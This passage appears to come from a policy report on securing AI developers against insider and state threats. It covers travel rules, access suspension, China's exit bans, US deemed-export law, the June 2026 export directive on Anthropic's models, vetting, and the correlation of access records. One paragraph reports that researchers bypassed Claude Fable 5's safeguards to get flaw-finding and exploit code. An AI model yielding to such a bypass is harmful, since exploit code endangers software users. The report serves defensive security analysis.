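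Under that rule, the researcher would report her trip to Singapore because of her talk, but a colleague flying there to see his parents would not report his. A list based only on destinations would treat the two trips alike. The destination still matters in some settings. US arms-export rules, for example, treat regular travel to certain countries as a warning sign that someone may divert controlled technology. But someone who wants to question a specialist will often find it easier to meet her at a conference in a neutral country than to get her to visit his own.

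Sandia also asks staff, whether or not they hold a security clearance, to report online events hosted by a foreign organisation. If the researcher cancelled her flight and gave the same talk by video, followed by an hour of questions, she could reveal just as much. A developer that requires reports only for travel would miss that talk.

American universities have lighter rules. National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), issued in January 2021, requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding to run a research security programme that includes travel security. The White House science office's July 2024 guidelines call mainly for training, with travel reports for particular research awards where the funding agency thinks the risk justifies them. Most university research is meant for publication, so a professor who explains her methods on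 a trip usually reveals little that won't be public in a few months.

### What a company can ask of uncleared staff

None of these rules covers the uncleared staff of a private AI developer, so an employee who can copy the company's most valuable file may have no legal duty to tell anyone about a trip abroad. SEAD 3 applies to people who have security clearances or hold sensitive government-related positions. The laboratory rules apply to the laboratories' own workforce, and NSPM-33 applies to institutions that take federal research money.

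At a developer with a classified contract, a cleared sales engineer who has never had access to the model weights may have to report a weekend in Toronto, while an uncleared employee with custody of the weights can spend a month in any country without reporting it. If the company simply copies the government's list of covered people, it will collect reports from staff who can open classified files but miss uncleared staff who can access the weights.

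The company has to fill the gap by contract. It can make travel reports a condition of holding certain kinds of access, which is fairer than requiring them in every employee's contract because someone who dislikes the condition can take another post. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues takes a similar approach, introducing notice of travel at its fourth sensitivity level. A workable clause would specify which trips count, how far ahead to report them, what happens to the traveller's accounts and devices, who sees the itinerary, and when the company deletes it. The company needs to guard the itineraries closely because a foreign intelligence service would want to know which hotel a weight custodian is staying in.

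The clause also needs proportionate penalties. The contractor rules in Part 117 call for a graduated scale of discipline for security violations, taking into account whether the employee acted deliberately, negligently or as part of a pattern. The same approach suits travel reports. An engineer who forgets to report a day trip should get a reminder. If the company threatens to dismiss him, he will learn not to mention the next one, and the security team will lose information it needs. Someone who hides three trips to see a competitor should face heavier discipline.

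A contract cannot stop an employee from crossing a border, so the company's strongest control is to turn off the employee's technical access before the trip.

### Devices and accounts during a trip

Companies usually have a researcher leave her work computer at home and lend her a laptop that contains her slides, a temporary email account and little else. If someone copies the disk in her hotel room, or a border officer makes her unlock the laptop, the loss is small. When she returns, the company keeps the laptop off its network and wipes it, examining it first if there was an incident on the trip.

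Her own phone is harder to deal with, because she will want it to call her parents and it probably holds two years of chat with her team. A developer that locks down laptops but leaves its chat application on private phones hasn't protected much of its research know-how. Before she leaves, the developer can at least sign her phone out of work accounts and delete the work messages stored on it.

If the company suspends her access to the weights, a thief who gets her password in Singapore can't use it to reach them. The company should make sure she knows about the suspension before she leaves, so that if someone puts pressure on her or her family, she can truthfully say that she has nothing to open. The suspension also makes suspicious logins easier to spot in the access log. A login by a custodian is routine in a normal week, but no one should be using her account while she is away, so any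 attempt should prompt a call.

The suspension has to cover everything that acts in her name. If a coding agent uses her credentials, disabling only her password may leave the agent running with full access to the weights for two weeks. The security team can use the dates in the travel report to switch off her accounts, keys and agents on the day she leaves, then restore them after the debriefing. If she extends her stay, the access should automatically stay off until she is back.

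At the invented developer, this would cause little disruption. If each of the 30 custodians is abroad for four weeks a year, two or three are suspended at any time on average. Staffing the hardened room around the clock takes between eight and nine full-time people, so enough custodians remain even when ten leave for the same holiday. A start-up with three custodians would have much more trouble, because two might be away when something breaks. It would have to appoint a deputy in advance or stagger their trips.

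Neither measure stops the researcher from telling the stranger how her team cut its training costs. The briefing does more good than the laptop for people who are valuable mainly for what they know.

### Making the trip wait for approval

Requiring approval gives the company a chance to change the trip before it happens. A reviewer who reads the researcher's plans might approve them if she takes a loan laptop and shows her slides to a colleague first. The reviewer might also ask her to wait until the company has announced the new model, or suggest that someone with less access give the talk. A report the day before departure comes too late for most of these changes.

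ODNI's *Frequently Asked Questions for Departments and Agencies*, published in 2017, says US agencies may refuse a private trip in the interest of national security. To do so, an agency must find that the trip poses an unacceptable national security risk and that the agency cannot reasonably ensure the safety of the traveller or the classified information. Agencies may also list pre-approved countries. An AI developer could adopt both the test and the list, but would also need to say who decides, how quickly, and to whom the employee can appeal. Without a deadline, a slow answer can have the same effect as a refusal, because the conference may fill the employee's place or the fare may double in the meantime.

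Requiring approval for the Singapore trip might help with the conference but do harm with the family visit. The company has a fair claim to control a talk she gives as its employee, and if it refuses, it can usually offer something in return, such as a later conference. It has little to offer in place of ten days with ageing parents. If it refuses that visit, she may resign and go anyway. What she knows would then be exposed permanently rather than for two weeks, and she would no longer owe the company a debriefing.

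This gives a company good reason to require approval only for work trips by people in the few most sensitive posts, and to rely on reports, briefings and suspended access for private trips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go further and recommend prior approval for trips from the fourth security level upward, where the attacker is a leading state's intelligence agency. A company facing that attacker has stronger grounds to ask for approval, but it still can't stop an employee from leaving, as a government can. China is the main example of a government doing this in AI.

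### How China moved from advice to approval

China's restrictions began as advice. In early March 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were warning leading AI founders and researchers against travel to the United States, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. The officials reportedly feared that experts would leak sensitive information, that American companies would buy valuable technology, and that foreign authorities might detain executives for diplomatic leverage. They did not ban these trips, but told executives to visit the United States and its allies only when necessary.

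Later that month, reports emerged that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer newly famous for its R1 model, was making staff who worked on its models hand over their passports. This would mean those staff needed permission to travel, even if no written policy required it. The reports relied on unnamed insiders, and it is still unclear how many of the company's roughly 130 employees were affected or whether the order came from the company or the state. Chinese state-owned firms were already known to hold their senior executives' passports.

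A year later, in March 2026, China's economic planning commission summoned Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing, questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, and told them they couldn't leave the country. The two men had founded Manus, a maker of AI agents, in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore, and Meta had agreed to buy it for $2 billion. This account comes from The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*, which cites the Financial Times and its three unnamed sources. The authorities had brought no charges, and Meta said the deal complied fully with the law.

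The commission blocked the purchase in April. By mid-August Manus was preparing to operate independently again, and Beijing planned to lift the founders' travel ban, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), which also relies on the Financial Times. Xiao had told staff he planned to return to Singapore soon. The order of events suggests that the ban gave the state leverage over the deal as well as time to investigate it, though no official has said so.

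In May, between the blocked deal and the plan to release the founders, Bloomberg reported that agencies were telling selected founders, researchers and executives at private AI firms that they needed permission to travel. Some engineers at private firms already had to report their trips, but didn't necessarily have to wait for approval. The Straits Times, which carried the story, named Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies affected. The sources were again anonymous, the industry ministry didn't answer questions, and the number of people covered isn't public.

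The authorities reportedly choose people by their importance to the country rather than by rank or employer. A company that bases travel rules on the grade of a post can lift them when someone changes jobs, but a researcher whom the state has listed by name might stay on the list after she leaves the laboratory.

The next step was a published law, State Council Order 841, which the government issued on 31 July 2026 and which took effect on 15 September. According to Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), the government can ban citizens who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security from leaving China again for six months to three years after they return. It can also stop someone from leaving if they break the rules on importing or exporting technology in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Trivium, a consultancy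 that follows Chinese policy, saw the order as further evidence that Beijing is serious about preventing transfers of important technology and technical knowledge.

Order 841 doesn't contain the approval rule that Bloomberg described. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, stress in *841 号令深度解读* that it creates no general requirement to get permission before leaving. They read it alongside Order 837, an earlier set of rules on Chinese companies' investments abroad. Order 837 matters for staff too, since a company that opens an office in Singapore will usually want to send engineers there. According to *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), by the Japanese trade-security centre CISTEC, Order 841 does provide a clear legal basis for exit bans of the kind the Manus founders faced, even where no one has broken a specific export law.

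The order also matters to AI developers outside China. RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล* cites a Kyodo report that the order is aimed at technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies. It is still unclear how the authorities will enforce it. If the travelling researcher were a Chinese citizen with parents in Shanghai, her employer's briefing would have to cover the possibility that she couldn't come back. The Manus founders were also living abroad when Beijing summoned them.

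In late September Bloomberg reported that China had extended its approval rule to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need consent even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). Agencies had notified several people and planned to add more, though the anonymous sources didn't know whether the rule covered every listed person's family. The reported aim is to keep know-how from reaching the United States. The rule could help by making it harder for executives to settle abroad, because the state could keep their families at home.

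Draft Chinese export controls reported in October could widen the effect of the exit bans. They would cover 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). One threshold is two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights) for models trained on data the state considers important. Open-source technology and published research would be exempt. If the draft becomes law, an engineer who shares protected weights or code abroad could break the technology-export rules, and Order 841 allows an exit ban for breaches that endanger technological security.

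Critics expect these controls to drive away some of the talent they are meant to keep. Bloomberg has warned that companies may find it harder to recruit and retain staff, and that ambitious engineers may move abroad early in their careers, before they are important enough to be listed. In *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, Nusca (2026) quotes Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. These predictions are plausible because engineers who expect to be restricted have time to leave first, but the rules are only a few months old, and testing the predictions would take years of data on where Chinese graduates go.

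A researcher in Hangzhou with the same invitation to Singapore would face different problems. If she is on the list, she has to apply before she can promise to speak, and there are no published criteria for what counts in her favour. Her husband may need permission to go with her. If she isn't on the list, she can go, but a successful talk might persuade an official to add her.

### Forbidding the trip

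A ban saves the work of judging each case. It suits trips that a reviewer would always refuse, such as a custodian's visit to a state known to be trying to steal the weights. SEAD 3 allows US agencies to prohibit private travel by the people it covers, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest bans for some roles at the highest of their five security levels. A short ban can also make sense. For example, a company might ask its ten best-informed people not to travel in the month before a major release, when its newest methods are worth most.

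A longer ban does more damage. If the developer's rule forbade the Singapore trip, the researcher would miss both the conference and the visit with her parents, even though a loan laptop and a suspended account would have removed most of the danger to the weights. Staff with relatives abroad would bear nearly all the burden. If a state imposes the ban, she can't escape it even by resigning, and it conflicts with the human right to leave any country, including one's own.

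A company can soften its own travel ban by letting researchers give up their access instead of the trip. A researcher would hand over her custodian duties some weeks before leaving, travel under the ordinary reporting rule, and apply for the post again when she returned. This protects the weights well, because she can't copy them without an account. It protects the training methods much less, because she still knows them. The methods lose value only as rivals catch up or the company publishes them, so a ban meant to protect them would have to last months or years, and few researchers would accept a post on those terms.

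## Foreign nationals' access under US export law

A developer's travel rules apply to the researcher because of what her account can open, but US export law may also restrict that account because of her citizenship, even if she never leaves San Francisco. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident (green card holder), or a protected refugee or asylee. An employer may therefore need a government licence before showing a file to one of its own engineers.

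The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most commercial technology, including technology with both civil and military uses. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and the technical data behind them. AI developers deal mostly with the EAR, but the ITAR may also apply if a model can answer questions about weapons.

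### When showing someone a file is an export

Suppose the researcher is a citizen of Singapore on a work visa who wants to read the training code for an unreleased model. Her employer must first determine whether the rule covers that code. BIS's published rule applies to "technology" and to source code (a program as people write and read it), but not to object code (the version a computer runs). Technology means information required to develop, produce or use another item, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Instructions for making a controlled chip would qualify. Software that its owner has already distributed widely to the public falls outside the EAR.

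The employer then asks whether it is releasing anything. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't one either, because it doesn't reveal the technology. If the researcher has permission to open the training code but never does, no export has taken place. At the invented developer, the security team had to worry about all seven unapproved accounts, but an export lawyer would start with the two that had opened the weights, using the access log as evidence.

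If there is a release, the last step is to ask whether sending the same technology to the person's country would need a licence. That depends on the country and on how the Commerce Department classifies the technology. Exceptions let companies release certain technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, according to Just Security, but no comparable exception covers nationals of China.

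These steps are harder to apply to AI than to chips or aircraft parts. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving an employee access to model weights is probably a release of technology, but that doesn't settle whether the access requires a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a classification for advanced model weights, but the Trump administration then announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the classification in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A developer now has to work out whether some other category covers its weights.

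Some of a model's answers may be controlled technology even if the model isn't. If a tester who is a foreign person gets a method for making a nerve agent, the company may have made a deemed export as soon as she reads it, even though nobody there decided to show it to her. The company can't always tell beforehand whether such an answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR.

### Which country counts

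The EAR and the ITAR treat people with more than one nationality differently. Under the EAR, only the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* gives the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a British citizen and keeps both passports. A release to him counts as a release to the United Kingdom. Under the ITAR, the same release would count as an export to every country where he has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency, according to *Key Definitions*, a Boston College guide for its staff.

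| Employee in the United States | Country under the EAR | Countries under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Indian citizen who later also became British | United Kingdom | India and United Kingdom |
| Former Chinese citizen, now only Canadian, on a work visa | Canada | China and Canada |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | None: not a foreign person | None: not a foreign person |
| Protected refugee from Iran | None: not a foreign person | None: not a foreign person |

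The former Chinese citizen in the table may need no licence for Commerce-controlled technology but may be unable to see any weapons data, because the State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. If she gets a green card, both restrictions end that day. But her parents still live in the same city, and anyone who could pressure her through them still can. The rule therefore does little to help a security team judge who is exposed to pressure from a foreign government.

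### What the application discloses

Each application for a deemed-export licence covers one person. BIS's *Deemed Exports Licensing Guidelines* ask for that person's passport, visa, work authorisation and résumé, along with a letter of explanation and the company's technology control plan. The letter gives the address where the company will release the technology, according to a summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024). The company should also identify the technology by its official classification instead of its trade name, and describe in detail how the person will use it.

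The government therefore learns where she has studied and worked, where she will be, and what technology she will see. Officials use the résumé to judge the risk of diversion, in which the technology reaches someone the licence doesn't cover. A collection of these applications would be as valuable to a foreign intelligence service as the access register.

Approval comes with conditions. Under one set of standard terms that BIS publishes, the foreign national certifies in writing that she understands the licence and won't pass the technology on without first getting any authorisation the EAR require. The company has to set up procedures that limit her access and send BIS a copy of them.

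While an application is pending, the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work. The delay does more harm in AI than in slower industries, because some training methods keep their value for only weeks. Applying for all foreign staff would also overload a developer's lawyers. If 500 of the hypothetical developer's 2,000 people with sensitive access were foreign persons, it would have to file 500 applications. If only 20 needed to see controlled material, it could file 20 and use its own access controls to keep the material from the other 480.

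### The technology control plan

A technology control plan describes those controls. Just Security reports that BIS looks for six elements in such a plan. The right-hand column below lists what each element could mean at an AI developer.

| Element BIS looks for | Possible form at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | A named executive who can refuse access even when a release is late |
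| Physical security | Rooms where screens show controlled material, with entry limited to approved staff |
| Information security | Access by named account, with logs of prompts and replies as well as files |
| Personnel screening | A check of each person's legal status and of government watch lists, with closer review for riskier posts |
| Training | Teaching testers to stop and report when a model produces something that may be controlled |
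| Self-evaluation | Regular comparison of the plan with the access that the company's systems in fact allow |

A developer with a good access register already does most of this work. For export law, it also needs to record each person's legal status and update the entry when they change visas, get a green card or take another citizenship. An outdated entry might keep a new permanent resident from work they may lawfully do, or give someone too much access by treating them as a national of a partner country after they have become a permanent resident somewhere else.

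The plan also has to cover shared tools. Suppose the invented developer's coding agent posts controlled source code in the company's 40-member chat channel. If three of the members who read it are foreign persons, the company may have made three exports.

### The "substantive contacts" test

A company can't tell from a person's legal status whether she is likely to pass information on. For judging that risk, Just Security points AI developers to section 126.18 of the ITAR, which addresses an employee's ties to particular countries.

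eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* covers foreign companies, foreign governments and international organisations that already have approval to receive US defence articles. It doesn't apply to American employers. For example, a British firm with approval to receive unclassified technical data about an American radar might employ an engineer who is also a citizen of another country. If the firm meets certain conditions, the section lets it share the data with him without asking the State Department again.

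One way to meet them is for the engineer to hold a security clearance from the British government. Otherwise the firm has him sign a non-disclosure agreement and screens him for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. Besides regular travel there, these include:

- recent or continuing contact with agents, brokers or nationals of the country;
- continued allegiance to it;
- business relationships with people from it;
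- a home there;
- a salary or other continuing payment from it;
- any other act that suggests a risk of diversion.

The firm must write down its screening procedure, keep the records for five years and give them to the State Department if it requests them for law enforcement. A notice on Justia (2011), from the month the department first issued the section, also requires the recipient to make an affirmative decision to allow access.

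Nationality alone doesn't bar anyone under this test. However, the firm must presume a risk of diversion if an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most tightly restricted countries, unless the State Department decides otherwise. The section also has a simpler route based on nationality. Employees whose only citizenships are from NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland can receive the material without contact screening, subject to conditions such as a non-disclosure agreement. The screening route is for recipients whose own national laws prevent them from using that exemption, so it is a weaker precedent for ignoring nationality than it first appears.

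An American AI developer can use the same screening questions, but it still needs State Department authorisation to show ITAR technical data to a foreign employee, even if the employee does well in the screening.

The questions also need adapting. The researcher's trip to Singapore would not count, because Singapore is not a restricted country, even though the stranger at dinner there asked about training costs. A colleague who visits his parents in Shanghai every New Year would show two signs of risk, regular travel and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, as would many other Chinese employees with close family at home. A conduct test that only counts signs will therefore exclude much the same people as a nationality bar. The company would do better to ask what each contact could lead to. Unlike a monthly call to family, a monthly salary from a Chinese laboratory gives the laboratory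 a claim on the employee's work.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners doing defensive computer security. Amazon researchers then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

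The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June Anthropic received an export control directive. The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). It expressly included deemed exports. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, Anthropic said the directive covered its own foreign employees and that the company was removing access for all users.

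Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's foreign staff lost access because the licence requirement applied to every foreign person, not because any employee was suspected. The letter made no exception for people who had helped build the models.

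The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported the administration's position that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, though it also reported that Commerce's own AI testing centre considered Anthropic's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

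A second letter from Lutnick, sent on 26 June, removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, without a licence, but still needed one for Fable 5, the version built for the public. Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms if circumstances changed.

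On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, as Cybersecurity News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company restored public access to Fable on 1 July.

### What better records could have done

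Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the shutdown by noting that the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Customers can open an account with an email address and a bank card, neither of which shows whether they hold a green card. Even perfect staff records would therefore not have kept Fable available to the public.

Staff should be easier to classify, because their employer knows who they are. American employers already check that every new hire may work in the country, but the standard form for this check doesn't separate foreign persons from everyone else. A refugee and an engineer on a temporary visa can both tick the box for non-citizens with permission to work, although only the engineer is a foreign person under export law. The form is also usually kept in a personnel file that isn't linked to the accounts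 staff use to access models.

Suppose the invented developer receives the same letter on a Friday evening, and 500 of its 2,000 people with sensitive access are foreign persons. If its register records everyone's current legal status, the security team can suspend those 500 accounts, along with any agents working under their logins, while the other 1,500 people keep working. Without that record, the team has to suspend all 2,000 or risk breaking the law while it searches personnel files over the weekend. The company should also know in advance which work it could no longer staff. If 22 of its 30 weight custodians were foreign persons, the remaining eight would not be enough to keep two people in the hardened room around the clock.

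Law firms drew similar lessons for the developers' customers. Baker McKenzie advised American companies to know which of their US team members could keep using a model under such an order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told both developers and customers to consider internal controls for establishing users' nationality. A company that collects this information must protect it and must not use it in ways that discrimination law forbids. As a precaution, human resources could hold the documents and give the security team only a yes or no for each account.

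The second letter suggests a less intrusive way to write such an order. It named organisations and allowed their foreign employees access, so Anthropic needed to know a user's employer but not her birthplace. Businesses can check employment quickly through company accounts. Although the government had to trust each organisation to choose its own people, it could review a list of organisations, which it couldn't do for millions of individual users.

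### Whether using a model is an export

The letter relied on Commerce's new claim that giving someone remote access to a model is an export. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June, and that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that legislators thought the bureau lacked this power.

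The Harvard Law Review essay reaches a similar conclusion from the wording of the rule. Someone who sends a prompt to Fable never sees its weights, its architecture or its source code. Commerce could answer that a user can still extract much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can reconstruct source code from it with enough work.

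The letter cited two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown thought the reported hacking abilities gave that concern some factual basis, but found no precedent for using the second power against every foreign person worldwide. At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said other agencies had not reviewed the measure and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

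Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. Anthropic complied, and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

This argument would matter most for staff who only query models. At the invented developer, the 30 custodians who can copy weights could come under the deemed-export rule whichever side is right. For the 1,700 people who only send prompts to unreleased models, access alone would come under the rule only if Commerce is right, although some of the answers they receive might be controlled either way. A register that separates query access from weight access would let the company apply whichever rule prevails.

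The main export rule on advanced computing since then, issued in November, doesn't settle the matter. It requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other places, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule uses Commerce's established power over where chips go, so Commerce doesn't need to show that using a computer remotely is itself an export. Mayer Brown had suggested a clearer approach for models, in which BIS would publish a control with technical thresholds. Developers would then know before a launch which models concerned the government, and could sort their staff in time.

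### Government help with vetting

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the agencies 120 days to form partnerships with AI developers. These partnerships "may include" help with vetting, threat intelligence, joint security tests and better protection for data centres.

The deadline fell on 3 October 2026. Because vetting is optional, the agencies could have met it by sharing threat intelligence alone. The memorandum also gives companies no right to demand help, makes the work depend on available funds, and doesn't require the agencies to publish what they have agreed. Public statements don't make clear whether the government has vetted any developer's staff as a result. Anthropic's 30 June list of four areas of closer cooperation with the government included testing before release, information sharing, joint research and common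 industry standards, but not vetting.

Companies have a strong reason to want government help with vetting, since even Thiergart and colleagues doubt that their private vetting scheme would stop a capable state. A background-check firm can confirm a degree and search court records, but it can't find out that an applicant's former supervisor works for a foreign intelligence service. A government agency might already know that.

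Just Security proposes that the government keep such information to itself and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would protect intelligence sources and might avoid conflicts with state laws that give applicants a right to see reports about them. But a rejected researcher would have little information with which to challenge the decision. An agency also has reasons to be overcautious, since it would take the blame for clearing a spy but not for keeping out a good engineer. A company could reduce the harm by treating the recommendation as one piece of evidence and offering the researcher less sensitive work while a second reviewer looks at her case.

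The June episode may also have made companies more wary of asking. If a developer sends the government a list of its foreign staff for vetting, another part of the government could use that list to restrict them. An agreement to use the list only for vetting would make the offer easier to accept.

### Judging by nationality or by conduct

Administration officials had earlier suggested a simpler policy of barring foreign employees of American developers from frontier models altogether. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order on AI.

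There is a serious case for such a bar. A company can apply it in an evening, as the letter to Anthropic required, while a proper investigation of one person may take months. It doesn't depend on foreign citizens answering honestly about their contacts, or on records from countries that won't share them. It also addresses the risk that a government will pressure loyal employees. China can stop some of its citizens from leaving and reportedly restricts the travel of some AI executives' families, so an employee may have to choose between her employer and her relatives.

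That last argument supports a much narrower rule than a bar on all foreign persons. The bar would deny access to a Canadian on a work visa but not to a naturalised American whose parents live in Beijing. Adding everyone with relatives in China would catch more of the people at risk of pressure, but it would also cover many American citizens, and the company would be judging them by their families. Neither version would address an American with no foreign ties who sells a training method because he is in debt.

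The bar would also deprive developers of many of their best people. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A bar would affect fewer than that, since some were Americans who had studied abroad and others had green cards or citizenship. But it could also drive away students who would have become permanent residents later. China is recruiting the same researchers, so a bar meant to protect American know-how could lead some of them to take it abroad.

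The case for judging individuals is that a reviewer can choose a measure that fits the particular risk. For the most sensitive roles, Just Security suggests adapting the criteria the US government uses for security clearances, which include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. A researcher with close relatives under a hostile government might keep query access but not become a weight custodian. Someone with an undisclosed foreign salary might lose all sensitive access, regardless of citizenship.

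Individual review depends on information that companies often lack. A skilled agent will hide the contacts that matter, so an honest researcher who reports relatives and conference dinners will look like a greater risk. Companies therefore need government help to find hidden ties, and controls such as two-person authorisation to limit what wrongly cleared staff can do. A nationality bar needs those controls too, because it does not restrict citizens' access.

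On this evidence, individual review is the better general rule, with exclusion by nationality only where the law leaves no practical choice. The clearest example is testing that tries to draw weapons information out of a model. The State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals, and a tester can't know what the model will write until she has read it. Just Security would keep those employees out of such tests but let them keep using models for other work. At the invented developer, 270 people see training code or run dangerous tests. A few of them might have to move to different projects, while everyone else would keep the access their jobs require.

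## Turning records into a decision

Suppose the travelling researcher's badge opens a door at the San Francisco office on the third day of her reported trip to Singapore. The badge record and her travel report each look ordinary alone, but together they suggest that somebody else has her badge or that she never left. The security team has to find out which and decide whether to do anything to her accounts in the meantime.

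### Joining the records

A travel report identifies a person by name, a building-entry record by badge number, and an access log by account. The team can compare these records only if the access register lists every badge, account, key and software agent that belongs to each person.

All the records also have to use the same time zone. Suppose the researcher leaves the office at 6 pm on 1 June and flies out that night. If the door system uses Greenwich time, it will record her exit at 1 am on 2 June, the first day of her trip. A program that compares only dates would report that her badge was used while she was abroad.

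Software can then build a timeline for each person, showing when she should be in San Francisco, when she should be abroad, and when the company doesn't know where she is. It compares each door entry or file access with the timeline and sends an analyst anything that doesn't fit. The uncertain periods matter because plans change, and a traveller who comes home two days early and goes straight to the office may not have updated her report.

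Some companies still track foreign travel and staff access in separate email chains, according to MacGlashing's sponsored article *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*. She works for a firm that sells software for combining these records, so she has a reason to stress the problem. Still, an analyst who had to search two inboxes would be unlikely to notice that an intruder was using a traveling employee's badge while the intruder was in the building.

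| What the records show | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A badge opens an office door while its owner is abroad | Someone has borrowed or copied the badge | She cancelled the trip | Phone her and look at the door camera |
| An account reads files from an office computer while its owner is abroad | A colleague has her password | A scheduled job is running under her login | Find the program or person behind the session |
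| An account logs in from a country that is on no travel report | A thief has her password, or she has hidden a trip | She forgot to report it, or a network service disguises her location | Phone her |
| An account copies far more than usual, then logs in from an undeclared trip | She is taking files abroad | She was moving to a new laptop and forgot the report | Find out where the copies went |

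The badge alert raises a factual question, which the team can usually settle with a phone call. It also gives little reason to suspect the researcher, who may be the victim. Bulk copying before an undeclared trip is harder to judge, because a loyal person could easily do both.

Undeclared trips are also hard for a company to detect. It has no border records, so it usually learns of one only if the traveller logs in from abroad, claims an expense or tells a colleague. Someone who takes a week's leave, carries the files on a drive and stays offline will give the company no sign of the trip. The company may still see the copying, so its rules shouldn't depend on knowing about the trip.

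The joined timeline is more intrusive than any of the individual records, since it shows when each person was at work, away or abroad. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, issued in July 2024, require US agencies to restrict vetting data to people who need it for their duties. They also require offices such as human resources, counterintelligence and employee assistance to share relevant information. A developer can do both by using software to join the records and show an analyst only the entries that triggered an alert. As with the prompt log, the person's name can stay hidden until the routine explanations have been ruled out.

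The researcher's manager may need to know that she can't open the weights until Thursday, but not that her badge triggered an alert. If he knew, he might treat her differently long after the analysts had cleared her. Alerts about the analysts themselves should go to someone outside their team.

### How much an alert proves

Most alerts will be about loyal people, because nearly everyone is loyal. Suppose the developer's rules cover 2,000 staff, of whom 2 are disloyal. The base rate, or the share of staff who are disloyal, is then 1 in 1,000. The detection and false alarm rates below are also assumptions, chosen to illustrate the arithmetic.

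Suppose 60 per cent of disloyal staff and 30 per cent of loyal staff travel abroad during the period. On average, the travellers include 1.2 disloyal people and about 599 loyal ones. Learning that someone has travelled therefore doubles the odds that she is disloyal, from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500. A security team that investigated everyone who went abroad would spend almost all its time looking into holidays and family visits.

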